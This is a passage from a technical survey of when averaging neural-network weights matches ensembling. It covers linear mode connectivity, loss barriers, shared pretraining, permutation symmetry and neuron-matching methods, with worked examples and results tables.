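If the network is linear in its weights between two ensemble members, the loss dips in the middle by an amount that depends on how much the members disagree. So if two members disagree on uncertain inputs but the loss between them is flat, that is a sign that the network is not linear there and that the ensemble has a lower loss than the averaged network.

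For example, suppose a photograph shows a cat. One member gives "cat" 0.5, "dog" 0.4 and "fox" 0.1, and the other swaps the last two numbers. Suppose every network on the line between them also gives "cat" exactly 0.5, while the rest of the probability moves steadily from "dog" to "fox". The loss is then flat at 0.69 along the whole line. Averaging the members' logits gives "cat" 0.56 and a loss of 0.59, because each wrong class gets a low probability from one of the members. With a curvature of 0 and a variance of 0.96, the formula predicts that the ensemble's loss is 0.12 lower than the averaged network's. The exact difference is 0.11.

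Linear mode connectivity requires only that the loss stay low on the line between the members' weights, which is a weaker property than agreement with the ensemble. For a flat loss to ensure that the averaged network matches the ensemble, the members must also agree with each other or the averaged network must be confident.

### What convexity guarantees

Each term of the formula is also the amount by which one of the methods improves on the members' mean loss, weighted by their shares. The averaged network's loss is below this mean by about $\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}$ times the curvature, and the ensemble's loss is below it by about $\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}$ times the variance. In the first row of the table, with curvature 0.4 and variance 0.1, the averaged network lowers the loss by 0.05 and the ensemble lowers it by 0.0125, which gives the difference of 0.0375 in the table.

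By Jensen's inequality, a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function's values. Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, so the loss of a logit ensemble is always at most the mean loss of its members. The same bound holds for the averaged network if the loss is also convex along the line between the members' weights. The inequality doesn't determine which of the two has the lower loss, because it only compares each with the members' mean.

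When the loss is convex along the line between the members, the averaged network's loss is at most the mean of theirs, but that mean can be high. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) examined the loss $(1 - w_1 w_2)^2$ of a network with two weights and proved that this loss, like that of deeper linear networks, is convex in each layer separately but not in all the layers together. For example, the networks $(3, 1/3)$ and $(3, 3)$ differ only in the second weight and have losses of 0 and 64. The averaged network, $(3, 5/3)$, has a loss of 16, which is well below the mean of 32 but far worse than the better member's loss.

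The comparison extends beyond two members. *Multi-Level Collaboration in Model Merging* (2025) sets it up for any number of models, with one set of shares for both the weights and the predictions. For $n$ members with equal shares, the steps above give

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{ens}} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{2n}\sum_i \Big(\mathbb{E}_x \operatorname{Var}_{Y}\big[f_Y(x; w_i) - f^{\text{ens}}_Y(x)\big] \;-\; d_i^{\top} H_{\mathcal{L}}\, d_i\Big)$$

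where $d_i$ is member $i$'s deviation from the mean weights and $H_{\mathcal{L}}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, not of the output.

Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Soup*, analysed $H_{\mathcal{L}}$, the averaged network's gain over its members, for language models. They branched several training runs off one pretrained model, varied settings such as the data order and the learning rate, and averaged the resulting weights. They assume that the loss is quadratic around a minimum. The expected excess loss of one branch is then $B + V$, where the bias $B$ arises because the branches' mean position is off the minimum, and $V$ is their scatter around that mean, weighted by the curvature. Averaging $N$ independent branches with the same scatter reduces this to $B + V/N$. Two branches remove half of $V$ and eight remove seven-eighths of it, but averaging does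 not reduce $B$.

In their experiments, the best mixture of two branches had a lower validation loss than either branch alone, so the loss curved upward between them. This result compares the mixture only with the individual branches, and an ensemble of the same branches might have lowered the loss by more or less than the mixture did.

### The test on fine-tuned image classifiers

Wortsman and colleagues tested their formula on copies of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They used three learning rates ($10^{-6}$, $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$), training images with and without heavy random distortion, and two random seeds. From these networks they formed 21 pairs:

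- six pairs that differed in learning rate
- three that differed in the distortion of the training images
- six that differed only in the seed
- six that joined a fine-tuned network to the starting point of fine-tuning

For each pair, they tried shares from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and evaluated every mixture on ImageNet and on five test sets with other kinds of images, such as sketches. At shares of 0 and 1, the averaged network and the ensemble are the same network, one member of the pair, which leaves 1,134 comparisons where the two could differ.

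They were more interested in the error rate than in the loss, but used the loss because it is differentiable. A network can lower its loss without changing its error rate, simply by being less overconfident. They addressed this with a calibration factor $\beta$, chosen for each pair, share and test set to give the averaged network its lowest loss. This could favour the averaged network in the loss comparison, although calibrating the ensemble instead gave very similar results in preliminary runs. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, the formula was far worse at predicting the difference in error.

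When the networks trained at the highest learning rate were excluded, the formula's value correlated strongly with the true differences in loss and error, and it generally had the same sign as the difference in loss. This is good evidence that the formula has the right two terms, but weaker evidence that it predicts the size of the loss gap accurately, because a formula that always gave half the true gap would also correlate with it perfectly.

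The fit was poor for networks trained at $10^{-4}$, which appear in nine of the 21 pairs. Wortsman and colleagues had not expected the approximation to be tight for these networks, because they end up far from the starting weights. The derivation depends on the curvature at a single point, which is a poor guide to the rest of the line when the line is long. For instance, if the loss climbs from both members to a high plateau, the curvature on the plateau is zero regardless of the plateau's height. High learning rates sometimes left an error barrier between two fine-tuned networks.

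Two-member ensembles tended to be more accurate than averaged networks on ImageNet, but less accurate on the shifted images. Networks are usually less confident on unfamiliar images, which should increase the formula's variance term and help the ensemble. If the formula explains the reversal, the loss must also curve upward more strongly on those images, so that averaging the weights gains enough to outweigh the larger variance term.

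The formula saves no work as a forecasting tool. Its first term requires labeled data to compute the averaged network's loss at several points on the line, and its second requires both members' logits on every input. Anyone who has those logits can average them and measure the ensemble directly.

### Whether flat paths and linear networks go together in practice

In trained networks, a flat loss and a nearly linear network often occur together. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) compared the signals inside an averaged network with the average of its members' signals. In pairs with linear mode connectivity, the two had nearly the same direction at every layer, though not always the same length. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) found that the match improves as the layers get wider. In wide enough networks, the cosine similarity between the averaged network's logits and the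 ensemble's was close to 1.

But cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors, which affects the loss. In the relation that *Do We Really Need Permutations?* tested, the signal halves at each layer. An averaged network with much smaller logits than the ensemble's would pick the same classes with far less confidence, and its loss would be higher unless its logits were rescaled.

The similarity can also be near 1 when averaging weights and averaging predictions change the logits in very different ways. If a member has logits $(10, 0)$, and averaging predictions moves them to $(10, 1)$ while averaging weights moves them to $(11, 0)$, the results have a cosine similarity of 0.995 although the changes are at right angles. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, measured the changes themselves. They trained 100 wide image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and grouped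 them into 50 pairs. In each pair they reordered the neurons of one network to match the other, which removes much of the loss barrier in networks this wide. They then mixed a little of the second network's weights into the first, and compared the direction in which the logits moved with the direction they moved when the second network's logits were mixed in instead.

For small shares, the angle between the two directions was large, whereas it would be zero in a network that was linear along the line. This matters for the last step of the derivation, which replaces the slope of the logits with their total change from one member to the other. For these pairs, the slope and the total change point in different directions near the ends of the line.

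The ensemble also had the lower loss:

| Stage of training | Average member | Averaged network | Logit ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 60 | 0.310 | 0.259 | 0.229 |
| Epoch 250 (end) | 0.235 | 0.222 | 0.185 |

The averaged network achieved about 63% of the ensemble's gain over the average member at epoch 60, but only about 26% at the end of training. This is not a clean test of the formula, because Kiss and colleagues chose each method's shares separately by validation accuracy and left the logits uncalibrated. At the end of training, averaging the members' probabilities instead of their logits lowered the loss further, to 0.167, but gave slightly lower accuracy, so part of the differences in loss comes from confidence.

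The averaged network can also come out ahead, and the clearest recent case is in language models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) continued the training of Llama 3.2 3B, a language model with about three billion weights, on four billion tokens (word pieces) of mathematical text. The resulting copies took three mathematics tests, as ensembles and as averaged networks with the same members:

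| Number of members | Ensemble, average accuracy | Averaged network, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.79% | 38.91% |
| 4 | 40.35% | 40.98% |
| 8 | 40.58% | 41.34% |

The averaged network's lead is small, and with eight members most of it comes from one test of school word problems, where the averaged network scored 54.96% and the ensemble 52.99%. On the other two tests, their scores were within a quarter of a percentage point of each other. We also can't tell from accuracy alone whether the averaged network had the lower loss.

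*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) reports a similar match when the weight changes from two fine-tuned copies are both added to the pretrained weights, which is not an ordinary average. The resulting network performed about as well as an ensemble of the two copies. When both changes are added at full strength, the pretrained network has a share of −1, and Jensen's inequality does not cover negative shares. Near-linearity would explain the match, because it does not require positive shares.

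Both results come from networks that started from the same pretrained weights. When *Pre-training under infinite compute* averaged language models trained from scratch, the averaged model scored about 35% on three general-knowledge and reasoning tests, close to guessing, while ensembles of such models scored between 57% and 64%.

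## How a shared starting point keeps networks averageable

Averaging worked for copies of one pretrained Llama model but failed for language models trained from scratch. The two cases differ in the loss along the straight line between the networks' weights. The loss usually stays low all along this line when the networks share pretrained weights, or even just the early part of one training run.

### Measuring the barrier

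For two networks with weights $w_0$ and $w_1$, the loss barrier is

$$B(w_0, w_1) = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \mathcal{L}\big((1-\alpha) w_0 + \alpha w_1\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(w_0) + \mathcal{L}(w_1)\big)$$

To measure the barrier, one evaluates a series of mixtures along the line on the same data and takes the highest loss. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) used 30 values of $\alpha$ and measured the error rate instead of the loss. They counted a pair as stable if the barrier was under two percentage points.

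The formula only makes sense for networks that are about equally good. Suppose two networks have losses of 0.2 and 0.6 and the loss rises linearly from one to the other. The highest loss on the line is 0.6 and the average is 0.4, so the formula gives a barrier of 0.2 even though there is no hump. Two later papers, *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) and *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), avoid this by subtracting the weighted average, $(1-\alpha)\mathcal{L}(w_0) + \alpha \mathcal{L}(w_1)$, at each point, which gives zero here. Kwok and colleagues measure the barrier on training data, while Juneja and colleagues use validation data, so barrier heights from different papers are hard to compare.

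Both versions can miss a hump in the loss that stays below the loss at the ends of the line. If the loss is 1.0 at both networks, dips to 0.2 a quarter of the way in from each end and rises to 0.9 in the middle, the barrier is zero, but the averaged network is far worse than the networks at the two dips. Juneja and colleagues therefore define the convexity gap as the largest barrier between any two points on the line. In this example it is 0.7.

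### Joint connectivity

An average of five networks usually lies on none of the lines between them. To check the whole region that the members span, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, compute

$$q = \mathrm{Acc}\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i w_i\Big) - \sum_i \lambda_i\, \mathrm{Acc}(w_i)$$

Here $q$ is the accuracy of the network made by mixing all the members' weights, with shares $\lambda_i$ that sum to one, minus the average of the members' own accuracies, weighted by the same shares. Lion and colleagues draw the shares at random, with every combination equally likely, and average $q$ over many draws. The members are jointly connected if this average is not much below zero. It was −68 percentage points for five independently trained 20-layer classifiers on CIFAR-100. For five that continued from a common early checkpoint it was +0.86, so the mixtures were on average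 slightly more accurate than their members.

This test is somewhat lenient. With five members, the largest random share averages 46%, so many of the mixtures lean towards one member. An equal average is further from all the members.

Low barriers between every pair of networks do not guarantee that the loss stays low when all of them are averaged together. Suppose three members span a triangle on which the loss is $0.1 + 27\lambda_1\lambda_2\lambda_3$, where each $\lambda_i$ is one member's share of the average. On each side of the triangle one share is zero, so the loss is 0.1 and every pair has a barrier of zero. At the equal average, each share is 1/3 and the loss is 1.1. Juneja and colleagues saw a milder version of this in fine-tuned language models, where the loss was higher in the middle of a triangle than along its sides.

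Connecting every member to one common reference guarantees even less. Lion and colleagues reordered the neurons of four networks to match a fifth, a standard repair for independently trained networks. Each of the four then had a low-loss line to the fifth but not to the other three, and $q$ on CIFAR-100 was still −45 points.

### Splitting one training run in two

Frankle and colleagues asked how much training two networks must share for the loss to stay low along the line between them. They trained a network for $k$ steps, made two copies of it, and trained each copy to the end with the data in a different random order. Then they measured the barrier between the two finished networks and repeated the experiment for other values of $k$.

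| Network | Images | Shared training needed for stability |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | handwritten digits | none |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

At $k = 0$, the copies start from identical weights and differ only in the random order and distortion of their training images. Those differences alone made averaging fail for all but the smallest network. On ImageNet, mixing the copies' weights gave networks no better than random guessing. The larger networks became averageable only when their copies also shared a short stretch of training.

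Networks needed more shared training on harder tasks. VGG-16 became stable sooner than ResNet-20 despite having many times more weights, so size alone doesn't explain the pattern. But the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 networks differ in both design and task, so the table doesn't show how much of the delay comes from each.

A later split leaves the copies less time to drift apart, which could confound this experiment. Frankle and colleagues tested for this by training the copies for the full number of steps after the split, whatever the value of $k$. The barriers hardly changed, so they depend on the state of the network at the split rather than on the training time left.

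Kwok and colleagues trained both copies on the same data in the same order, so the only difference was a small change to one copy's weights at the moment of copying. Changing a single weight early in training reliably produced a barrier between the finished networks, but the effect faded quickly as the split moved later. Early training therefore amplifies any difference between the copies, and data order is just the most common source of one. Networks were less sensitive if they were wider or shallower, or if their learning rate rose more gradually at the start of training, but none of these changes removed the sensitivity completely.

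*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the splitting experiment with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. The loss along the line again falls as $k$ grows. For late splits, the loss is nearly constant along the line, but the curvature still varies noticeably along it. Two copies can therefore share a basin even if the loss surface is flatter around one than around the other.

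### Fine-tuning from the same pretrained weights

Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights share a very long period of training, so they should be easy to average. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) tested this in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* with image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned pairs of them on chest X-rays and on photographs, clip art and quick drawings of everyday objects, and compared them with pairs trained on the same images from random weights.

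There was generally no barrier between the fine-tuned networks, and some mixtures of their weights performed slightly better than either network. The pairs trained from random weights had clear barriers, even when both networks in a pair started from the same random weights.

Neyshabur and colleagues also formally defined a basin as a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The loss inside must stay close to its average over the region, and it must rise just outside. For photographs, the region around a pair of fine-tuned networks had an average test error of 21.1%, and a typical point differed from that average by about 0.4 percentage points.

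Distance in weight space doesn't explain the result, although the fine-tuned networks were closer together. On clip art, two fine-tuned networks were 178 apart and two trained from random weights were 822 apart. On chest X-rays the distances differed much less, at 200 and 255, but still only the networks trained from random weights had a barrier. Kwok and colleagues also found that distance and barrier height were strongly correlated in some settings but not in others.

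### When a shared start is not enough

Fine-tuning can move networks out of the basin where they started, especially at the high learning rates that left barriers between networks in *Model soups*. That paper compared ensembling with weight averaging on randomly chosen pairs of its fine-tuned classifiers. Both methods were accurate at moderate learning rates, but ensembling was more accurate at high ones.

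It doesn't follow that lower rates are always better. Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?*, trained image classifiers with many different settings and averaged them in pairs. They found that the gain from averaging depends on the noise in training, which they estimate as

$$\tilde S = \frac{\eta}{B(1-\mu)}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $B$ is the number of examples in a batch, and $\mu$ is the momentum, the share of each step that carries over into the next. Doubling the batch size cancels the effect of doubling the learning rate. The gain rises with $\tilde S$, peaks and then falls. This explains an otherwise puzzling pattern in their results. With batches of 16, raising the learning rate reduced the gain, because the noise was already past the peak. With batches of 128 or 256, raising it increased the gain.

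On CIFAR-100, pairs of networks trained at a learning rate of 0.2 gained a median of 1.2 points from averaging, while pairs trained at 0.01 gained 0.2 points, although the individual networks were about 75% accurate in both cases. This is probably because the higher learning rate adds a little noise that spreads the networks out within a basin, so averaging helps more, whereas too much noise carries them into different basins.

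Ramé and colleagues tested two other ways of breaking the condition. They fine-tuned networks from the same pretrained weights, either within mild ranges of training settings or within extreme ones, and gave the members' new output layers either the same starting weights or different ones. These are the accuracies on artworks with 20 members:

| Output layers | Training settings | Averaged network | Ensemble |
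|---|---|---|---|
| same start | mild | 67.3% | 66.1% |
| different starts | mild | 65.0% | 67.5% |
| same start | extreme | 56.6% | 64.3% |

Extreme settings hurt both methods, partly because they produced some poor members. The averaged network lost nearly 11 points, while the ensemble lost fewer than two. Different output layers improved the ensemble, which benefits from the added diversity, but made the averaged network worse.

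If networks differ only in their output layer, averaging their weights averages their logits exactly. But the training signal reaches the earlier layers through the output layer, so different output layers push the earlier layers in different directions, even if those layers began with identical weights. One remedy is to train a single output layer first, with the rest of the network frozen, and start every member from the result. This keeps the members' weights closer together.

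Fine-tuned copies of a network don't always share a basin, and the clearest counterexample comes from language models. Juneja and colleagues studied copies of BERT, a language model from 2018, that differed only in the random seed, which set both the output layer's starting weights and the order of the data. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had similar accuracy on ordinary test sentences but formed two groups. Loss stayed low along the straight line between the weights of two copies in the same group, but rose sharply along the line between copies in different groups.

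The groups had also learned different rules. One relied on shared words, so it would tend to accept that "the doctor called the nurse" follows from "the nurse called the doctor". The other was sensitive to sentence structure. A copy's group predicted its score on such trick sentences much better than the flatness of its solution did. Longer training did not bring the groups together. Copies near the boundary sometimes drifted into the larger group, while those near the centre of a group became more firmly settled in it. Juneja and colleagues also found separate groups on two other tasks, recognizing paraphrases and judging grammar.

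One seed controlled both the output layers and the data order, so the experiment can't show which of them made the copies diverge. The results of Ramé and colleagues make the output layers a plausible cause.

### Large transformers

Most of these experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and used networks that are small by current standards, but the basic pattern has held up in large transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) still lists only two common ways to get a straight path of low loss between networks: sharing the early part of training, or rearranging the weights of separate networks to align them. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, needed the second method for transformers that were pretrained independently, because mixing their weights directly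 led to large loss barriers.

Averaging checkpoints from a single training run works on much larger networks than Frankle and colleagues tested. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports that averaging late checkpoints of a language model with 13 billion weights reduced the swings in its test scores, as did ensembling the same checkpoints.

Extra pretraining can make copies harder to average. Kwok and colleagues confirmed that pretrained networks tolerate changes to their weights that are orders of magnitude larger than those that separate copies of randomly initialized networks, but the tolerance varied greatly between tasks. They fine-tuned BERT from checkpoints saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 steps of pretraining, and on two language-understanding tasks the barriers between copies were highest for the last checkpoint. Text-generating models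 with billions of weights showed the same trends. It is therefore not safe to assume from the splitting experiments that more shared training always helps fine-tuned language models, and the barrier has to be measured for each model and task.

### Connected networks that gain nothing

An averaged network can match an ensemble only if its loss is low. For cross-entropy, the ensemble's loss is never above the members' mean loss, so an averaged network whose loss is 0.5 above that mean is at least 0.5 worse than the ensemble. A low loss doesn't guarantee a match, because the ensemble's loss can be far below the mean while the averaged network's only equals it.

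Two identical networks have a barrier of exactly zero, and averaging them returns the same network. Ramé and colleagues express this for squared error by splitting the expected error of an average of $M$ members into

$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{var} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{cov}$$

plus a remainder that grows with the distance between the members' weights. Here "var" is the variance of one member's prediction across training runs, and "cov" is the covariance between two members' predictions. If the members always agree, the covariance equals the variance and the sum stays the same for every $M$. With a variance of 0.04, ten uncorrelated members would reduce that part of the error to 0.004, while ten identical ones would leave it at 0.04.

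Networks fine-tuned with very low learning rates come close to this case. In *Model soups*, the averaged network and the ensemble had similar accuracy at these rates, but only because ensembling gave little benefit. Both were less accurate than at moderate rates.

Even when the loss stays low between members that disagree, their averaged network can do worse than their ensemble. In the earlier example of the cat photograph, the loss was flat along the line between the members, but the ensemble's loss was lower. The members with different output layers in the test on artworks are probably a real example. Their averaged network reached 65.0%, which was 2.5 points behind the ensemble but better than the 62.9% that Ramé and colleagues report for a single network picked by validation accuracy. A check for barriers against single networks could therefore easily have passed it.

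## Independently trained networks: why averaging fails and what neuron matching repairs

Two networks trained from different random starting weights usually end up in different loss basins, and averaging their weights then gives a useless network. This happens partly because the neurons in a layer have no fixed order. The random start determines which neuron learns which function, so averaging position by position mixes neurons with different functions. Reordering one network's neurons to match the other's repairs some of the damage.

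### Two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons

A simple example is a network with one input $x$ and two hidden neurons. Each neuron multiplies $x$ by its incoming weight, applies ReLU and multiplies the result by its outgoing weight. The network outputs the sum of the two results.

| Network | Neuron 1 (in, out) | Neuron 2 (in, out) | Output at $x = 3$ | Output at $x = -3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
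| A | (1, 2) | (−1, 1) | 6 | 3 |
| B | (−1, 1) | (1, 2) | 6 | 3 |
| Average of A and B | (0, 1.5) | (0, 1.5) | 0 | 0 |

Network B is network A with its two hidden neurons swapped, so both networks and their ensemble compute the same function. But the two neurons' incoming weights are negatives of each other, so averaging A and B makes both weights zero, and the averaged network outputs zero for every input. If we swap B's neurons back before averaging, the average is A itself.

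The same holds for any layer whose activation function acts on each neuron separately. Let $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ be the weights and biases that feed into the layer, $W_{\ell+1}$ the weights that lead out of it, and $P$ a permutation matrix, which reorders a list. The changes

$$W_\ell' = P\,W_\ell, \qquad b_\ell' = P\,b_\ell, \qquad W_{\ell+1}' = W_{\ell+1} P^{\top}$$

leave the network's output unchanged, because the outgoing weights undo the reordering. This property is called permutation symmetry. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about $10^{55109}$ such reorderings for ResNet-50, a common image classifier, against roughly $10^{82}$ atoms in the observable universe.

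Two independently trained networks differ in the order of their neurons and also learn somewhat different features. Reordering the neurons cannot remove the difference in features.

### How badly averaging fails

Lion and colleagues trained five 20-layer classifiers from different random starts on each of three image collections. They mixed the weights in random shares, as in their test of joint connectivity, and compared the mixtures with the members. On CIFAR-10 the mixtures were on average 71.74 percentage points less accurate than the members, while the ensemble was more accurate than them:

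| Images | Random guessing | Mixtures of weights | Average member | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 21.3% | 93.0% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 5.3% | 73.4% | 78.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.5% | 1.6% | 55.4% | 62.9% |

Averaging the weights of independently trained language models fails in the same way. *Pre-training under infinite compute* trained networks on the same 200 million tokens of web text, each with a different random start and data order, then averaged the weights of two or four of them. The single network in the table is the smallest size that the paper trained.

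| Test | Random guessing | One network, 150 million weights | Average of two | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | about 25% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 25.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 50% | 60.9% | 54.8% | 55.3% |
| SciQ (science) | 25% | 64.9% | 24.7% | 23.9% |

Averaging did work for the copies of Llama 3.2 3B that the same paper trained further. Those copies shared their starting weights, but they also trained at a learning rate of 0.00003, a hundredth of the rate that worked best for the small networks trained from scratch, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the shared start from that of the lower learning rate. For the networks trained from scratch, the paper abandoned averaging and trained a single new network to imitate the ensemble.

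Differences in what the networks have learned do not fully explain these failures. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (May 2026) studied networks that process data made of linked nodes, such as molecules or road maps. Each node in such a network repeatedly combines its signal with those of its neighbours, which smooths out differences. Independently trained members agreed closely. On classification tasks, an ensemble of five assigned less than 1% more probability to the correct answers than a single network, compared with about 20% in earlier work on images.

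Averaging the members' weights still failed. In classification, even the best averaged network was less accurate than the worst single network. In regression, where the task is to predict a number, the averaged networks were about as accurate as always predicting the same value. On one dataset of molecules, the averaged network scored better on a measure that combines accuracy and confidence, but its uncertainty estimates were almost the same for every molecule and so had no practical use.

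Averaging can therefore fail even when the members compute nearly the same function, as in the two-neuron example. Vieira and colleagues attribute the failure to permutation symmetry. Their experiment fits that explanation but doesn't test it, since they averaged the weights without reordering any neurons.

### The permutation conjecture

In 2021 Rahim Entezari and co-workers conjectured that neuron order accounts for nearly all of the barrier. They proposed that if a network design has enough neurons in its layers, almost any two networks that SGD finds can be joined by a straight line of low loss once the neurons of one are reordered. The many basins in the loss landscape would then be copies of a single basin.

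Reordering a network's neurons does not change its predictions, so an ensemble of matched networks is equivalent to the original deep ensemble. One averaged network could replace that ensemble if matching put all the members in one basin and the averaged network there predicted like the ensemble. The conjecture covers only the first condition.

Theory supports neuron matching in a simple case. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) analyses networks without activation functions, which multiply their input by a series of weight matrices. When the matrices are square and invertible, the solutions with zero loss fall into separate pieces, according to the signs of certain determinants. No continuous path of solutions connects two pieces, because a determinant would have to pass through zero on the way. Swapping two neurons flips the sign of a determinant, moving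 the solution to another piece. The paper proves that after suitable swaps, a path of zero loss joins any two solutions. But the path may bend, so the theorem does not imply that averaging their weights works.

The conjecture would be false without its restriction to networks that SGD finds, because Ainsworth and colleagues constructed solutions that no reordering of neurons can connect by a straight line of low loss. They conclude that low barriers come from how networks are trained rather than from their architecture. Consistent with this, they found that barriers between matched networks were high before training and fell gradually during it.

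### How to match neurons

Ainsworth and colleagues proposed three ways to find a good order. Activation matching runs both networks on the same data, records how strongly each neuron responds to each example, and pairs the neurons whose responses are most alike. For one layer this is an assignment problem, like giving each worker one task so that the total working time is as short as possible, and fast exact algorithms exist for it. Each layer can be matched separately, and one pass over the training data is enough.

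Weight matching uses no data. It looks for the order that makes the second network's weights as close as possible to the first's. Reordering does not change the length of a list of weights, so the smallest distance goes with the largest dot product. For the two-neuron networks A and B, the dot product is 2 in the original order:

$$(1)(-1) + (-1)(1) + (2)(1) + (1)(2) = 2$$

If we swap B's neurons it is $1 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 7$, so weight matching swaps them.

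In a deeper network, the best order for one layer's neurons depends on the order in the layers next to it, and finding the exact solution is NP-hard once there are more than two layers of weights. The algorithm therefore looks for a good solution one layer at a time. It picks a hidden layer, keeps the order of all the others fixed, solves the assignment problem for that layer, and repeats this across the layers until nothing changes. This takes between seconds and a few minutes.

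The third method uses training to search for the neuron order that minimizes the averaged network's loss. It gave the lowest barriers but needed far more computation. The other two performed about equally well.

With these methods, Ainsworth and colleagues produced the first pair of independently trained ResNets with no barrier between them on CIFAR-10. But Kiss and colleagues point out that the networks had 16 to 32 times the usual width and used layer normalization, which rescales signals separately for each input, instead of the batch normalization standard in ResNets. On ImageNet, a barrier remained after matching.

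### Variance collapse and its correction

Depth is a second obstacle. Entezari and co-workers found in experiments that the barrier between matched networks shrank with width but rose sharply once simple networks had more than a few layers. *REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022) traced this to signals weakening inside the averaged network.

Matched neurons are similar but not identical. Across a set of inputs, the signals $X_1$ and $X_2$ of a matched pair typically have a correlation $\rho$ of about 0.4. In the first layer, the averaged network's neuron receives exactly the mean of the two signals. If both have the variance $\sigma^2$, then

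$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\frac{X_1 + X_2}{2}\Big) = \frac{1+\rho}{2}\,\sigma^2$$

With $\rho = 0.4$, the variance drops by 30% to $0.7\sigma^2$ because the fluctuations that the two neurons do not share partly cancel.

The next layer receives these weakened signals and averages again. If each layer kept 70% of the variance, only 3% would be left after ten. The calculation is exact only for the first layer, but the same pattern appears in measurements. In an averaged network of 35 layers, the variance was close to zero by the end. In averaged VGG and ResNet-50 networks, it fell more than tenfold. When the last layers give nearly the same signal for every input, the network can hardly tell the inputs apart. An ensemble averages only the final outputs, so the signals inside each member keep their full strength.

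The correction, also called REPAIR, restores the strength of the signals. For each neuron, it measures the mean and the standard deviation of the signal in both original networks on training data. It then shifts and rescales the averaged network's signal until

$$\mathbb{E}[X_{\text{avg}}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[X_1] + \mathbb{E}[X_2]}{2}, \qquad \operatorname{std}(X_{\text{avg}}) = \frac{\operatorname{std}(X_1) + \operatorname{std}(X_2)}{2}$$

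For a first-layer neuron with a correlation of 0.4, this means multiplying the varying part of the signal by $1/\sqrt{0.7}$, or about 1.2.

For an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, matching and rescaling together left a barrier of 1.5 points, about 90% lower than matching alone. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, adding rescaling cut the barrier from 76 points to 20. A typical ResNet-50 has an accuracy of about 76%, so the network averaged after matching alone had almost no accuracy left. Even with rescaling, the averaged ResNet-50 was far less accurate than its members, whereas an ensemble of two such networks normally beats both.

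### Symmetries that reordering does not cover

Equivalent networks can differ in more than the order of their neurons. The toy network $a \cdot b \cdot x$ has one hidden neuron, so there is nothing to reorder, but averaging still fails for members such as $(3, 1/3)$ and $(1/3, 3)$, which split the same scale differently between the two weights. Ainsworth and colleagues mention this rescaling and the possibility of moving features from one layer to another, but leave open how much either matters in practice.

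Transformer weights can be changed in still more ways without changing the network's function. Where two weight matrices are multiplied with no activation function between them, any rotation $R$ of the signal can be inserted and undone, since $W_2 W_1 = (W_2 R^{\top})(R W_1)$. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) lists such rotations alongside permutations as changes that preserve a network's function. Permutation matching also relies on activation functions that act on each neuron separately, and Lion and colleagues note that transformers contain operations that do not act this way.

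*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) extended the allowed changes beyond permutations. Kiss and colleagues credit it with the first demonstration of linear mode connectivity for transformers. A low barrier does not by itself mean that the averaged transformer matches an ensemble.

### More than two networks

Most of this evidence concerns pairs of networks, but ensembles often have five or more members. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes two versions of the conjecture. In the weak version, any two networks can be connected by reordering their neurons, but a network may need a different order for each network it is paired with. In the strong version, one order per network connects it to all the others. Averaging several networks needs the strong version, and the paper argues that the existing evidence supports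 only the weak one.

The paper reports some progress towards the strong version. A single reordering was enough to keep two training runs connected at every step of training, and the barriers among three networks fell as the networks became wider.

Besides matching four networks to a fifth, Lion and colleagues tried a variant of weight matching that considers all five together. These are the average losses of accuracy in random mixtures, in percentage points:

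| Images | No matching | Matching to one reference | Joint matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −71.74 | −25.84 | −14.64 |
| CIFAR-100 | −68.16 | −44.89 | −41.02 |
| Tiny ImageNet | −53.78 | −46.30 | −44.54 |

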